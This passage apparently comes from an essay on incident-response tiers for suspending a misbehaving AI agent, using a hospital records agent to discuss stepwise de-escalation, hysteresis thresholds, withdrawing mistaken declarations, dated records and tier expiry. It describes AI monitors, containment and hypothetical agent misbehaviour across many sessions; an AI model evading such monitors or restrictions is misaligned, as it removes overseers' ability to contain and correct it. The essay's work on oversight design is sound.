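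A full explanation may take too long to require every time the tier is lowered. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably fix it. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. Under CISA's draft plan for cyber incidents, officials likewise consider the full scope of an incident and whether their measures have worked before they end the response.

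Responders could therefore lower the tier in steps. Once they have verified containment and tested the monitors, the hospital's agent might go from tier three to tier two, which lets it read records but not change them. After a successful replay, it might edit a few hundred records a day, while responders keep a clean copy of each and a person checks the changes. Unrestricted use could wait until investigators understand the cause, or until the agent has done enough supervised work to make a serious fault unlikely. Each step lets the agent do slightly more and gives responders evidence they couldn't get from a suspended agent.

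For triggers based on a count, the threshold for lowering the tier should be below the threshold for raising it. Suppose a plan raises the tier when an AI misbehaves in more than 500 sessions a day. If the count varies between 480 and 520, a plan with a single threshold might change tier several times a week, and hospitals would have to switch back from paper soon after switching to it. The plan could instead lower the tier only after the count has stayed below 250 for seven days and the monitors have passed their tests throughout.

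Some declarations turn out to be mistakes, and these should be quicker to end. If investigators prove that an employee altered the records by hand, they have no reason to take the agent through supervised trials. They should withdraw the declaration, as nuclear plants do when a faulty sensor has prompted one, and leave the ordinary restrictions on the employee's account in place.

Whoever lowers or withdraws a tier should record the date, the evidence and the reasons. OpenAI revised its public account of the Hugging Face intrusion several times. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such changes are a failure only if made silently. A dated record lets others judge a decision by what the people who made it knew at the time, as the WHO's review committee tried to do for Margaret Chan.

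### Tiers that never come down

If these checks are too demanding, a tier can stay high long after the danger has passed. The person who lowers it will get the blame if something goes wrong the next day, but will probably get little blame for leaving it up another week. Meanwhile, clerks doing the agent's work by hand make mistakes across hundreds of wards, and perhaps nobody connects those mistakes with the suspension.

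The Associated Press compared the colours for cyber incidents to the US Department of Homeland Security's terror alert system, which had five levels and lasted from 2002 to 2011. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle one, so Americans could learn little from it. CISA's cybersecurity alerts had a related weakness. They didn't convey small changes in the danger, which is partly why CISA (2023) considered a national colour or number for cyber risk.

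If a tier expires on a set date, someone has to justify keeping it. Under a US law on recovery from cyberattacks, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident, which gives responders access to a special fund. The declaration ends after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it, according to CISA's draft, and the Secretary can end it sooner. An AI suspension would need a much shorter period, perhaps a week, because it disrupts people's work every day it lasts.

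Letting a tier expire automatically is dangerous if the developer still can't see what its agents are doing. The developer might also let the tier expire to avoid an awkward decision or to avoid paying for tests. The plan could instead require a named person to choose at each deadline between renewing the tier and lowering it by one step, and bar any lowering until the monitors have passed a test. The developer would then have good reason to run the test promptly, because any delay would keep its own model restricted.
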